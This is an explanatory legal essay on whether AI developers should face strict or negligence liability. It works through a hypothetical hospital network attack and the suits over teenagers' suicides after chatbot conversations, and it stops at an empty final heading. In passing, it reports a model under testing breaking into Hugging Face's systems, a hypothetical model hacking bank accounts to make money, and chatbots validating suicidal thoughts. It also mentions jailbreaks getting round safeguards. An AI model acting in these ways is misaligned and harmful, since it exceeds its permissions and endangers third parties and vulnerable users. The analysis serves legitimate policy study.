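# Capability-based versus conduct-based liability for general-purpose AI systems

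## Two grounds for holding an AI developer liable

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wronged them for compensation. When the injury involves an AI model, lawyers disagree about what should make the model's developer liable. Conduct-based liability depends on what the developer did or failed to do. Its usual form is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under capability-based liability, the developer pays for harm that results from what the system can do, even without proof of carelessness. This idea comes from strict liability, which courts already apply to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that stay very risky however carefully people do them. Older cases call these activities "ultrahazardous"; the current American term is "abnormally dangerous."

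The two answers can be far apart. Suppose a company releases an AI model after months of testing. Its staff measured how well the model could break into computers, trained it to refuse to help with break-ins, and set up monitoring to catch customers who asked anyway. An intruder gets past these safeguards, uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's network, and disables its computers. Doctors can no longer see a patient's records or drug orders, and the patient dies.

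Under negligence, the patient's family will probably get nothing from the developer, because it took reasonable care. The intruder is liable, but the police may never find him, and he may have no money. The hospital might owe something if it left its network badly protected. If neither pays, the family bears the loss. Under a strict rule that covers this kind of danger, the developer pays, and its testing records are no defence.

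In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil supposes that OpenAI runs all the standard checks before releasing GPT-5, and that someone then "jailbreaks" the model (gets round its refusals) and uses it to run a massive internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to hold. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) find it plausible that a developer would be liable under existing law if it released a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and without reasonably effective safeguards, and a criminal used the model to build a computer worm that did millions of dollars of damage. Both cases involve a capable model and a criminal who misuses it, but the companies behaved differently, which is enough to change the result in negligence.

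### What the family would have to prove

In a tort suit, the injured party is the plaintiff and the party they sue is the defendant. In the hospital case, the plaintiff would be the patient's family or estate, who could sue the developer, the hospital, the intruder, or all three. The hospital could also sue for the damage to its equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that American tort law is mostly state law, and that judges rather than legislatures developed much of it, case by case. A plaintiff who wins can recover compensatory damages, which aim to make up for the loss, and in egregious cases punitive damages as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable claims settle before judgment, so a liability rule matters largely because it affects how much the two sides settle for.

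State and federal courts have started to hear the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models (Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*). Several concern suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. A plaintiff who sues in negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

The first is duty, meaning that the defendant had a legal obligation to be careful towards the plaintiff. Duty is usually easy to establish where the harm is physical, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not depend on a contract, so it does not matter that the patient never used the model. Courts sometimes narrow the duty when the harm comes through someone else's misconduct. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers hold valid driving licences.

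The next element is breach, the failure to take the care that the duty required. The family's claim fails here because the developer tested the model well. The family would have a basis for arguing breach if the developer had skipped the tests or ignored the results.

To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection was direct enough for the law to recognise, which usually means that the defendant could have foreseen an injury of that sort. On the first point, the family has to show that the intruder would have failed if the developer had taken the precaution it neglected, not just that he would have failed without the model. The intruder's crime is a further obstacle, since courts tend to treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of causation when the defendant could not have foreseen it. The victim may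 also never learn that an AI system was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues illustrate with a stolen bank password.

The last requirement is damage, meaning an injury of a kind that courts compensate, such as a death or broken equipment. Lost revenue on its own often does not qualify, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss.

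Strict liability removes breach from this list, so the family would not need to find the test that the company skipped, or pay an expert to explain why a careful company would have run it. On duty, a court would ask whether the developer's activity belongs to the small class subject to strict liability, rather than whether the developer had to be careful. Courts usually decide this by applying tests from the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law.

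Under strict liability, the family must still show that the model contributed to the attack and that the attack led to the death, but it no longer has to trace the death to a particular careless act. Weil adds that strict liability covers only foreseeable harm arising from whatever makes the activity inherently dangerous. For example, the owner of a pet tiger is liable without proof of fault if it bites someone, but a person who slips on the owner's icy path has to prove negligence.

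The type of damage can matter even more under strict liability than under negligence. Reports in July 2026 revealed that an OpenAI model undergoing tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into several other services. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that such incidents call for strict liability, but concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for risks of physical injury and property damage. The only data reported stolen was a set of answers to a hacking benchmark, a loss that may fit neither category. A death in a hospital would not raise this problem because it is a physical injury.

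The family might also have a claim under products liability, the law on defective goods, and some of its rules impose strict liability. But they would have to show a defect in a product, and according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and what stops it

The model in the hospital case is general-purpose, meaning that its developer trained it on broad data and it can do many kinds of task. Ramakrishnan calls such models foundation models and contrasts them with narrow models, which learn from data about a single domain. A narrow model might drive a car or diagnose diseases, but not both. Developers first train a foundation model on a huge body of text, including much of the internet, and then add skills through further training. The resulting model can write software, answer medical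 questions and operate a computer by itself.

Liability depends partly on what a developer can be expected to foresee. The maker of a diagnostic tool can list most of the ways it might hurt someone, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot come close to doing so. Many of the skills that do harm are also ones that people pay for. A hospital's security staff, for example, could use the same model as an intruder to find a flaw and fix it first.

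Arguments about dangerous models often conflate capabilities, propensities and safeguards. A capability is what a model can do when somebody gets it to try. A propensity is what it tends to do in use. A safeguard is whatever stops a capability from causing harm, such as identity checks on customers, monitoring for suspicious requests, or the power to suspend an account. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a safeguard that works by changing a propensity.

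The hospital's attacker exploited a capability. The model could break into networks, and although it had a low propensity to help people do so, the attacker overcame that and the other safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example where the problem is propensity instead. A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The OpenAI incident looks more like this example, because no outside criminal directed the model.

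A model's capabilities are hard to pin down, which makes them a less solid basis for a legal rule than they sound. Ramakrishnan points out that a little extra training, or additional software around the model, can considerably raise its performance on a task, so a developer may not know before release everything that its model can do. Safeguards are even less solid. He quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested. And if a developer releases open weights, meaning that it publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, run and alter, a user with modest technical skill can remove the safeguards and keep the capabilities.

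### Three rules that go by the same name

"Capability-based liability" can refer to quite different rules, and the hospital case does not come out the same way under all of them.

**Strict liability for developing any advanced model.** Developing the model triggers liability, and the model's capability is the reason for calling that activity dangerous. Weil takes this approach when he compares developing frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, to blasting or keeping wild animals. The family would have a strong claim under this rule. But the rule would apply very broadly because it doesn't limit the kind of harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a complete novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay the wallet's owner, and he expects virtually all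 courts to reject that. Weil's version is narrower because it requires the harm to arise from the activity's inherent danger.

Ramakrishnan discusses a narrower rule that a defender of strict liability might propose, which would impose **strict liability only for harm that flows from a named dangerous capability**. The list would include the ability to design new pathogens but not the ability to send emails very efficiently. In the hospital case, the outcome would then depend on how the intruder got in. If the model carried out the attack itself, step by step, the death flows from a capability that a legislature might well have named. If the intruder only had the model write a convincing email that tricked a nurse into giving up her password, the family would probably have to prove negligence.

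A statute could require special care from developers whose models pass a capability threshold and exempt smaller developers. Capability would determine who owes the duty, but liability would still depend on conduct. The family would have to prove breach, and would probably lose against a developer that had tested well. The closest existing American laws are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. As Ramakrishnan describes them, both require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. California's legislature also wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care". Neither law's disclosure requirements amount to a duty of care that an injured person could sue on.

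Under either of the strict rules, an ability that harms nobody creates no tort claim. If a model could design a pathogen but nobody uses it to do so, nobody has an injury to sue over. Under a licensing system, by contrast, officials can act on a capability before it causes harm. A threshold statute could also give officials that power, but a private negligence suit under it would still require an injury.

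Real proposals mix these elements. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill published in July 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. No state has enacted it. The bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, which suggests strict liability for developing them. But it defines a frontier model partly by capability, as one that can do tasks in at least two domains of human thought and is capable of causing catastrophic harm. It also sets a size threshold, which requires the developer to have carried out a training run of more than a suggested 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

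Even then, the bill would impose strict liability only for harm that is in fact catastrophic, such as a hundred deaths, five hundred serious injuries or a billion dollars of property damage within a year. One death in one hospital falls far short of those thresholds. The family's best hope would be a separate clause on "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", and a court would have to decide whether disabling a single hospital qualified. If it did not, the family could still bring any negligence claim they had before, because the bill leaves other law in place.

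### Where the main writers stand

Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, because a developer that follows best practice may still produce an unsafe model and will usually escape a negligence claim. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, because AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some additions, mainly because general-purpose models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer, and strict liability does not account for those benefits. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that any single rule will work and would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use of AI and the type of harm.

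Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about what the law should become, but they agree that negligence is now the only ground of liability that clearly applies to AI developers. If the family sued today, the outcome would probably depend on whether the developer had breached its duty of care.

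## How negligence judges a developer's conduct

Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants in most negligence cases do not dispute that they owed a duty of care. The exceptions matter for AI developers because much of the feared harm would come through other people's actions. People generally have no duty to stop a stranger from hurting a third person unless they have custody of the stranger or have made the danger worse.

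OpenAI is making a similar argument in a federal lawsuit in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company wants the suit dismissed, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. In the hospital case, the family would answer that a developer increases the danger by making a capable hacking tool available to criminals. If the court agreed, the next question would be breach.

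### Pricing a precaution

A jury normally decides, with little guidance, whether the defendant took reasonable care. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The standard is objective, and Choi points out that it would hold an unpaid hobbyist to the same expectations as a paid expert. A developer therefore could not defend itself by saying it didn't know about a commonly used technique, but the standard would not require it to have adopted cutting-edge research that few practitioners use.

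Judges and scholars often make the idea more exact with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Care is lacking when

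B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is how much the probability falls. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 billion harm, and its developer could run an extra round of safety tests before release for $20 million. The developer would find and fix some of the flaws, reducing the chance of harm to 0.2%.

- Expected loss without the tests: 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million
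- Expected loss with the tests: 0.2% × $10 billion = $20 million
- Saving: $30 million, for a cost of $20 million

A developer that omits the tests is therefore negligent. If it runs them, it has met its duty, and the victims bear the remaining $20 million of expected harm. That is an average over 499 releases in 500 that cause no harm and one that causes $10 billion of harm, none of which the victims recover from the developer. The developer doesn't have to keep adding precautions until the risk is gone. If a second round of tests cost $15 million and cut the chance of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would reduce expected harm by only $10 million, and a careful company could skip it.

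The calculation is easy given the probabilities, but nobody can reliably estimate them for frontier models. If the first round of tests would have cut the chance only to 0.35%, it would have reduced the expected harm by $15 million, and leaving it out would not be negligent. There is no long record of past releases that an expert could use to tell 0.2% from 0.35%. The burden is also larger than the bill for the tests, since it includes losses from delay and from useful work that a more cautious model refuses to do.

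### Industry custom and a company's own rules

Since jurors can't easily price a test, both sides will look for a benchmark, most obviously what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a departure from the industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them helps a defendant less. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions, in which two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available safety device. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a missing test just by showing that its rivals skipped it too.

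Frontier developers have also set rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add if they find them. American courts commonly let a jury hear that a company broke its own rules, but those rules do not set the legal standard. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court added that if a company's rules demand more than reasonable care, breaking them is not evidence of negligence. A developer that skipped a promised test would therefore argue that the promise went beyond what the law required, and the plaintiff would reply that the company's own safety staff had thought the test necessary.

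Choi doubts that "reasonable" care has a definite meaning in this field yet. Software engineers have argued for years about which practices are reasonable, with little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists broad principles such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". Choi still sees some grounds for optimism, because commercial developers all use similar methods and form a fairly small community.

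Until they reach a consensus, he suggests that courts could judge AI developers as they judge doctors and lawyers in malpractice suits. A doctor is liable only for departing from the customs of the profession, and where the profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough to avoid liability. Under this standard, experts would have to testify about what AI companies do, which would bring the companies' practices into the open. Courts could still condemn practices that are obviously unacceptable. Malpractice law would also help some plaintiffs, because it is exempt from the usual bar on claims for purely economic loss.

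Choi's broader reason for preferring negligence is that it directs attention to the people who design and test a model. In his view, rules that depend on a system's technical characteristics let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm it does. This objection applies to capability-based liability in general and doesn't depend on the malpractice standard.

The malpractice standard largely gives up the protection of *The T.J. Hooper*. If every frontier company tests too little, inadequate testing becomes the custom by which each is judged. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that competition could produce this result, because one company's irresponsible practices weaken the others' incentives to be careful. In medicine, licensing boards and long compulsory training shape customs from outside any one hospital. AI development has neither, and a handful of companies dominate its frontier, so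 the defendants would set much of their own standard.

### Statutes as evidence of care

A legislature can settle some questions of care in advance. If a driver breaks a speed limit and hits someone, the victim can use the violation to prove breach under a doctrine called negligence per se. The doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In those cases, van der Merwe and colleagues write, courts often treat a violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance is not a complete defence, because courts usually regard legal requirements as a minimum.

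California nearly wrote the general duty of care into a statute for frontier models in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol explaining how they would meet a "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing, or materially enabling, a "critical harm". Examples of critical harm included a mass-casualty weapon and a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The state attorney general would have enforced the bill, which gave victims no new right to sue.

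Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The veto left the common law unchanged. A few days earlier, Choi had pointed out that courts could hear negligence claims against AI developers without waiting for a statute.

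The law that California did enact, SB 53 of 2025 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), instead requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Ramakrishnan notes that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk extends to a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But SB 53 lets each company decide how much testing is enough.

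For a plaintiff, the main value of these laws is probably that they put the developer's commitments in writing. A developer that departs from its published framework has broken both its own rules and a statute. It is less clear that this would be negligence per se, because SB 53 is about catastrophes, which it defines as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. If one hospital patient dies, the developer can argue that this isn't the kind of harm the legislature meant to prevent. By contrast, another California law, SB 243, lets some people injured by companion chatbots sue the operator directly.

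### The suits over teenagers' deaths

Plaintiffs have already tested some of these ideas in court. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had released them to minors without adequate safeguards. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the chatbots' words were speech protected by the First Amendment and that the app was not a product.

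In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including negligence. It also held that the chatbot was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Ramakrishnan treats the ruling as some initial evidence that plaintiffs can get a negligence claim to a jury when a model behaves egregiously. The evidence is limited because a judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury decided whether Character Technologies had been careless.

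*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, is ongoing. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they allege that he turned to ChatGPT in distress, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. They claim under both strict liability and negligence. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Raine* and similar suits allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous. One related suit, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, concerns a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly validated his delusion that she was plotting against him. Ramakrishnan quotes the plaintiff's allegation, which bears directly on breach, that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, approved the model's release "with full knowledge that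 safety testing had been truncated".

OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, disputes breach. As Ramakrishnan quotes it, the company says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, that the model passed, and that it had built-in guardrails. The answer also alleges that Adam already had a mental illness, which bears on causation. If the case reaches a jury on negligence, the testing records will probably be the main evidence, because OpenAI relies on them to show that it took reasonable care.

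In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of *Raine* with about a dozen similar suits (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen in all). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that four of the eight suits the plaintiffs described in their motion rely on negligence per se. By December 1, 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

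A central issue is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside products liability. If the company wins that argument, the families will still have their negligence claims but will have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The states cite, for example, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Public promises are the basis of the claim in these suits, whereas in a negligence suit they would only be evidence of whether the company took reasonable care.

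### Whether the release itself can be careless

In the hospital case the developer did its testing, so the family might argue instead that it should never have released a model so good at breaking into networks. Weil thinks negligence law doesn't accommodate this argument. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, he says that courts ask whether the defendant should have taken marginal precautions, such as another test or a better filter, not whether it should have carried on the activity at all. Some failures of frontier models come from emergent behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, and Weil writes that in those cases "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

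A decision to release a model despite a serious remaining risk can be described as doing too much of a risky activity, as Weil sees it, or as doing that activity carelessly. Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil and finds the second description more natural. He cites cases in which judges have treated such a decision as a possible breach of duty.

*Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) arose from the death of a woman who had taken a diet drug. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The duty ranges from giving a warning to taking the drug off the market. *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) is an English case about a woman struck by a ball from a nearby cricket ground. Lord Reid said that if nobody could play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at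 all".

These cases counter Weil's claim that negligence cannot reach the decision to release, but they would not help many plaintiffs. The cricket club won in *Bolton* because players had hit the ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords thought the risk too small to make the club liable. Lord Reid's remark therefore did not decide the case. The plaintiff in *Lance* was allowed to pursue her claim, but a drug that is too harmful for anyone has no good use to weigh against the danger, whereas a general-purpose model has many.

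Under the Hand formula, if the precaution is to withhold the model altogether, the burden is the model's full value to its developer and everyone else. In the earlier example, the risk left after testing had an expected cost of $20 million, so releasing a model worth $1 billion would not be negligent.

The third Restatement recognises that a judge may also rule out a claim that merely making a product is negligent, because of the wider social interests at stake. Ramakrishnan doubts that many judges would do this for AI. Social norms excuse a driver who takes the scenic route and so exposes more pedestrians to danger, but in his view they don't excuse a company that releases a system knowing that it might do serious harm in ways the company can't predict. He thinks a developer that told a jury it had no way of reducing such a risk would be inviting punitive damages. He found no AI developer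 that had tried this defence in a case about a model's misbehaviour. The developers in those cases had all said, as OpenAI did in *Raine*, that they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan makes the stronger argument about what courts can do, but Weil is right that much of the harm would go uncompensated. When the benefits of releasing a model outweigh a known risk, negligence law permits the release, and the people who are hurt bear the loss.

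### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

A plaintiff who proves carelessness must also show that it caused the injury. Blaming the model will not help developers much. Choi thinks a company that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if it should have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if it could not foresee exactly what the system would do. A California statute, AB 316, now prevents defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

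Weil raises a harder problem, which is that the plaintiff must show that the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. Lawyers sometimes call this tortious-aspect causation. Suppose a model gives someone dangerous advice after its developer negligently skipped a round of tests. The victim has to prove that the tests would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the company would have held the model back or added a safeguard. Weil argues that this may be difficult to prove because nobody can trace the advice through the model's inner workings, and he would use strict liability instead.

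Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the developer skips the $20 million tests and the $10 billion harm occurs. The tests would have cut the chance of that harm from 0.5% to 0.2%, so, assuming they created no new risks, there is a 60% probability that they would have prevented it. A civil plaintiff needs only more than 50%, so the victims win.

Suppose the developer skipped a much cheaper test that would have cost $1 million and cut the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.4%. The test would have saved $10 million in expected losses, ten times its cost, so skipping it was plainly careless. But it would have prevented only one disaster in five, so victims who prove breach can still lose because the ordinary standard of proof requires them to show that the test would probably have prevented their harm.

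Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. They did so for people with cancers caused by asbestos, who could rarely prove whose asbestos had made them ill. Many courts also presume that a victim would have heeded a warning the manufacturer failed to give, because this is very hard to prove.

He relies particularly on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). Staff at a naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to show that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

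In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. No one saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because it was so clearly at fault. Ramakrishnan expects clear fault to help plaintiffs with causation in AI cases too. Juries usually decide breach and causation together, and judges give more latitude on causation to a plaintiff with strong evidence of breach. He adds that strict liability might hurt some plaintiffs, because judges who heard no evidence of fault could become stricter about causation, though he calls this speculative.

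This helps someone who can prove serious carelessness, but not the hospital patient's family, who can't prove any. It may also work less well for a skipped test than for a missing lifeguard, because a lifeguard can rescue a swimmer directly, while a test prevents harm only if it finds the flaw and the company acts on the result. A court could extend the presumption about warnings and assume that the developer would have acted on a bad result, but the victim would still need evidence that the test would have found the flaw.

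## The legal tests for an ultrahazardous activity

Whether the hospital patient's family could rely on strict liability depends on a test that judges and scholars have been revising since the 1860s.

### A reservoir and a coal mine

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, who owned a mill in Lancashire, hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. Old mine workings ran beneath the site. The builders noticed vertical shafts full of soil and rubbish but did not take reasonable care to deal with them. When the reservoir was at least partly full, the water broke through the shafts, ran through the old workings and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine.

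The mill owners themselves had not been careless. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, Lord Cairns noted in the House of Lords that they apparently took no part in the work and did not know it was unsafe. English law at the time did not usually hold people responsible for the carelessness of their independent contractors, so Fletcher needed a rule that did not depend on the owners' fault.

In 1866 an appeal court, the Exchequer Chamber, ruled for Fletcher, whose mine had been flooded by water from Rylands's reservoir. Mr Justice Blackburn wrote that a person who gathers something dangerous on his land for his own purposes is normally liable for the damage that naturally follows if it escapes. He compared the flood to escaped cattle eating a neighbour's corn and to fumes drifting from an alkali works. The owner might avoid liability if the victim was at fault, or perhaps if the cause was an act of God,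 but having been careful was no defence.

The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, but Lord Cairns limited the rule to a "non-natural use" of land, by which he seems to have meant bringing in something that was not there naturally, such as a large body of water. If water had collected through natural use of the land and then seeped into the mine, Fletcher would have had to protect himself. Later judges made the phrase depend more on danger. Brennan, in a teaching podcast on tort law, gives their definition as a "special use bringing with it increased danger to others", which excludes ordinary uses of land.

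Two dam bursts in England, in 1852 and 1864, killed more than 300 people in total. A later House of Lords judgment, reproduced on judy.legal, suggests that the judges in *Rylands* must have had the danger from reservoirs "vividly in mind".

### From two conditions to six factors and back

American lawyers took up the idea but made it less dependent on land. Under the first Restatement, in 1938, an activity was "ultrahazardous" if it involved a risk of serious harm that even "the utmost care" could not eliminate and it was not a "matter of common usage". According to the commentary, an activity is in common usage if most people, or many people in a community, customarily do it. Driving was therefore exempt, even though careful drivers sometimes kill people.

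The second Restatement, in 1977, changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and replaced the two conditions with six factors. Under section 520, which Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reproduces, a court considers:

- (a) whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to people, land or goods
- (b) how likely it is that any resulting harm will be great
- (c) whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
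- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- (e) whether the activity is inappropriate to its location
- (f) how far the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community

A plaintiff does not have to win on every factor. Common usage, which had ruled an activity out in 1938, now only counted against strict liability. Factor (c) also helped plaintiffs, because a risk could now qualify if it remained after reasonable care, even if extraordinary care would have removed it. But defendants could now argue under factor (e) that their location was suitable, and under factor (f) that the community needed what they did. Factor (e) reflects the views of William Prosser, who led the early drafting and read *Rylands* as a case about a reservoir in the wrong place, above coal mines.

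Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, calls this test "spongy and indeterminate". The third Restatement, published in 2010, went back to two requirements. Under its section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors take reasonable care, and is not one of common usage. "All actors" includes customers and bystanders as well as the defendant, so a risk that would disappear if they behaved reasonably does not count. This makes it harder to apply section 20 to criminal misuse of AI.

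Common usage became a bar again, so an activity falls outside section 20 if enough people do it, however dangerous it is. The rule itself no longer mentions location or social value. Under the commentary, location can still bear on how large the risk is and whether the activity is common, but an activity's value is not a direct factor.

There was a good reason to drop factor (f), the comparison of an activity's value with its dangers. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, points out that courts already make this comparison in negligence cases where the proposed precaution is to stop or move the activity. Courts that can make it well do not need strict liability, and those that cannot will also apply factor (f) badly. New York's highest court had made a related point in *Spano v. Perini* (1969), where blasting for a city tunnel wrecked a garage. Even if the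 tunnel was well worth building, the court still had to decide whether the blasters or the garage's owner should pay for the damage.

The case for the common-usage bar is weaker. As Simons explains, the third Restatement justifies it partly by reciprocity. Drivers expose one another to similar risks, so it is fair for each to bear the losses that nobody's carelessness caused, whereas a blaster's neighbours expose him to no comparable risk. The commentary adds that a common activity usually benefits people across the community, while an uncommon one may benefit only a few. Simons thinks this second argument is hard to apply, because almost everyone gains from blasting if it makes buildings cheaper. A tiger's owner might also value its company as much as other people value the company of their dogs.

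The economist Shavell (2024) calls it a serious policy mistake to require that an activity be uncommon, because this exempts every common activity, however dangerous. Sykes doubts that rarity is a good measure of an activity's worth. Few companies make jet aircraft, but that does not show that the world has too many jets, and people take many car trips that are not worth the risk to others.

State courts can keep using the six-factor test from 1977 instead of the 2010 test, because Restatements do not bind them. Maine's highest court adopted the 1977 test in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009, excerpted in Open Casebook), when the 2010 test was already in draft. The outcome of a suit against an AI developer could therefore depend on how useful the developer's activity is to the community in one state but not in another.

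### What the judge decides

Juries usually decide breach, but under the second Restatement a judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. According to the commentary, this is a judgment about a whole enterprise, and a jury should not decide whether an industry that a town may depend on has to pay for harm it could not prevent. The jury can still decide whether the activity caused the injury and how much the victim should receive.

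If a state's highest court held that training frontier models was abnormally dangerous, lower courts in the state would have to apply the holding to other developers, whereas a jury's finding that one developer was careless settles only that dispute. Judge Richard Posner, in a 1990 opinion described below, says that judges deciding this question mostly need general facts of the kind found in books and reports, such as accident rates, rather than testimony about one accident. He would allow a hearing if a crucial fact could not be settled otherwise, but he found no reported case in which a court treating the question as one of law had held one. Some courts, including Arkansas's, treat the whole question as one of fact.

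### Which harms and which victims count

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Simons quotes an example from the second Restatement about a bear that escapes and falls asleep on a road at night. If a careful driver hits it, the bear's owner is not strictly liable, because the danger of keeping bears is that they maul people. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away into killing their young. Washington's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is ultrahazardous due to flying debris and shock waves, not noise that upsets nervous animals.

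This limit is the closest the ordinary doctrine comes to the narrower rule Ramakrishnan discusses, which would apply only to harm from a named dangerous capability. Under both, a court must identify the danger before it can decide whether the injury came from it.

The third Restatement also does not let people sue in strict liability if they were hurt because they approached the activity to benefit from it. If a tiger escapes from a zoo and injures a neighbour, the neighbour can sue in strict liability, but an injured visitor has to prove negligence. The commentary treats airline passengers like the visitor. Someone who uses a chatbot and is harmed by its answers would probably be in the same position, while the hospital patient, who never used the model, would be more like the zoo's neighbour.

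Under the second Restatement, a victim's ordinary carelessness did not reduce the damages, but knowingly accepting the danger could defeat the claim. The third Restatement instead lets a court reduce the damages in proportion to the victim's share of responsibility.

### The leaking tank car

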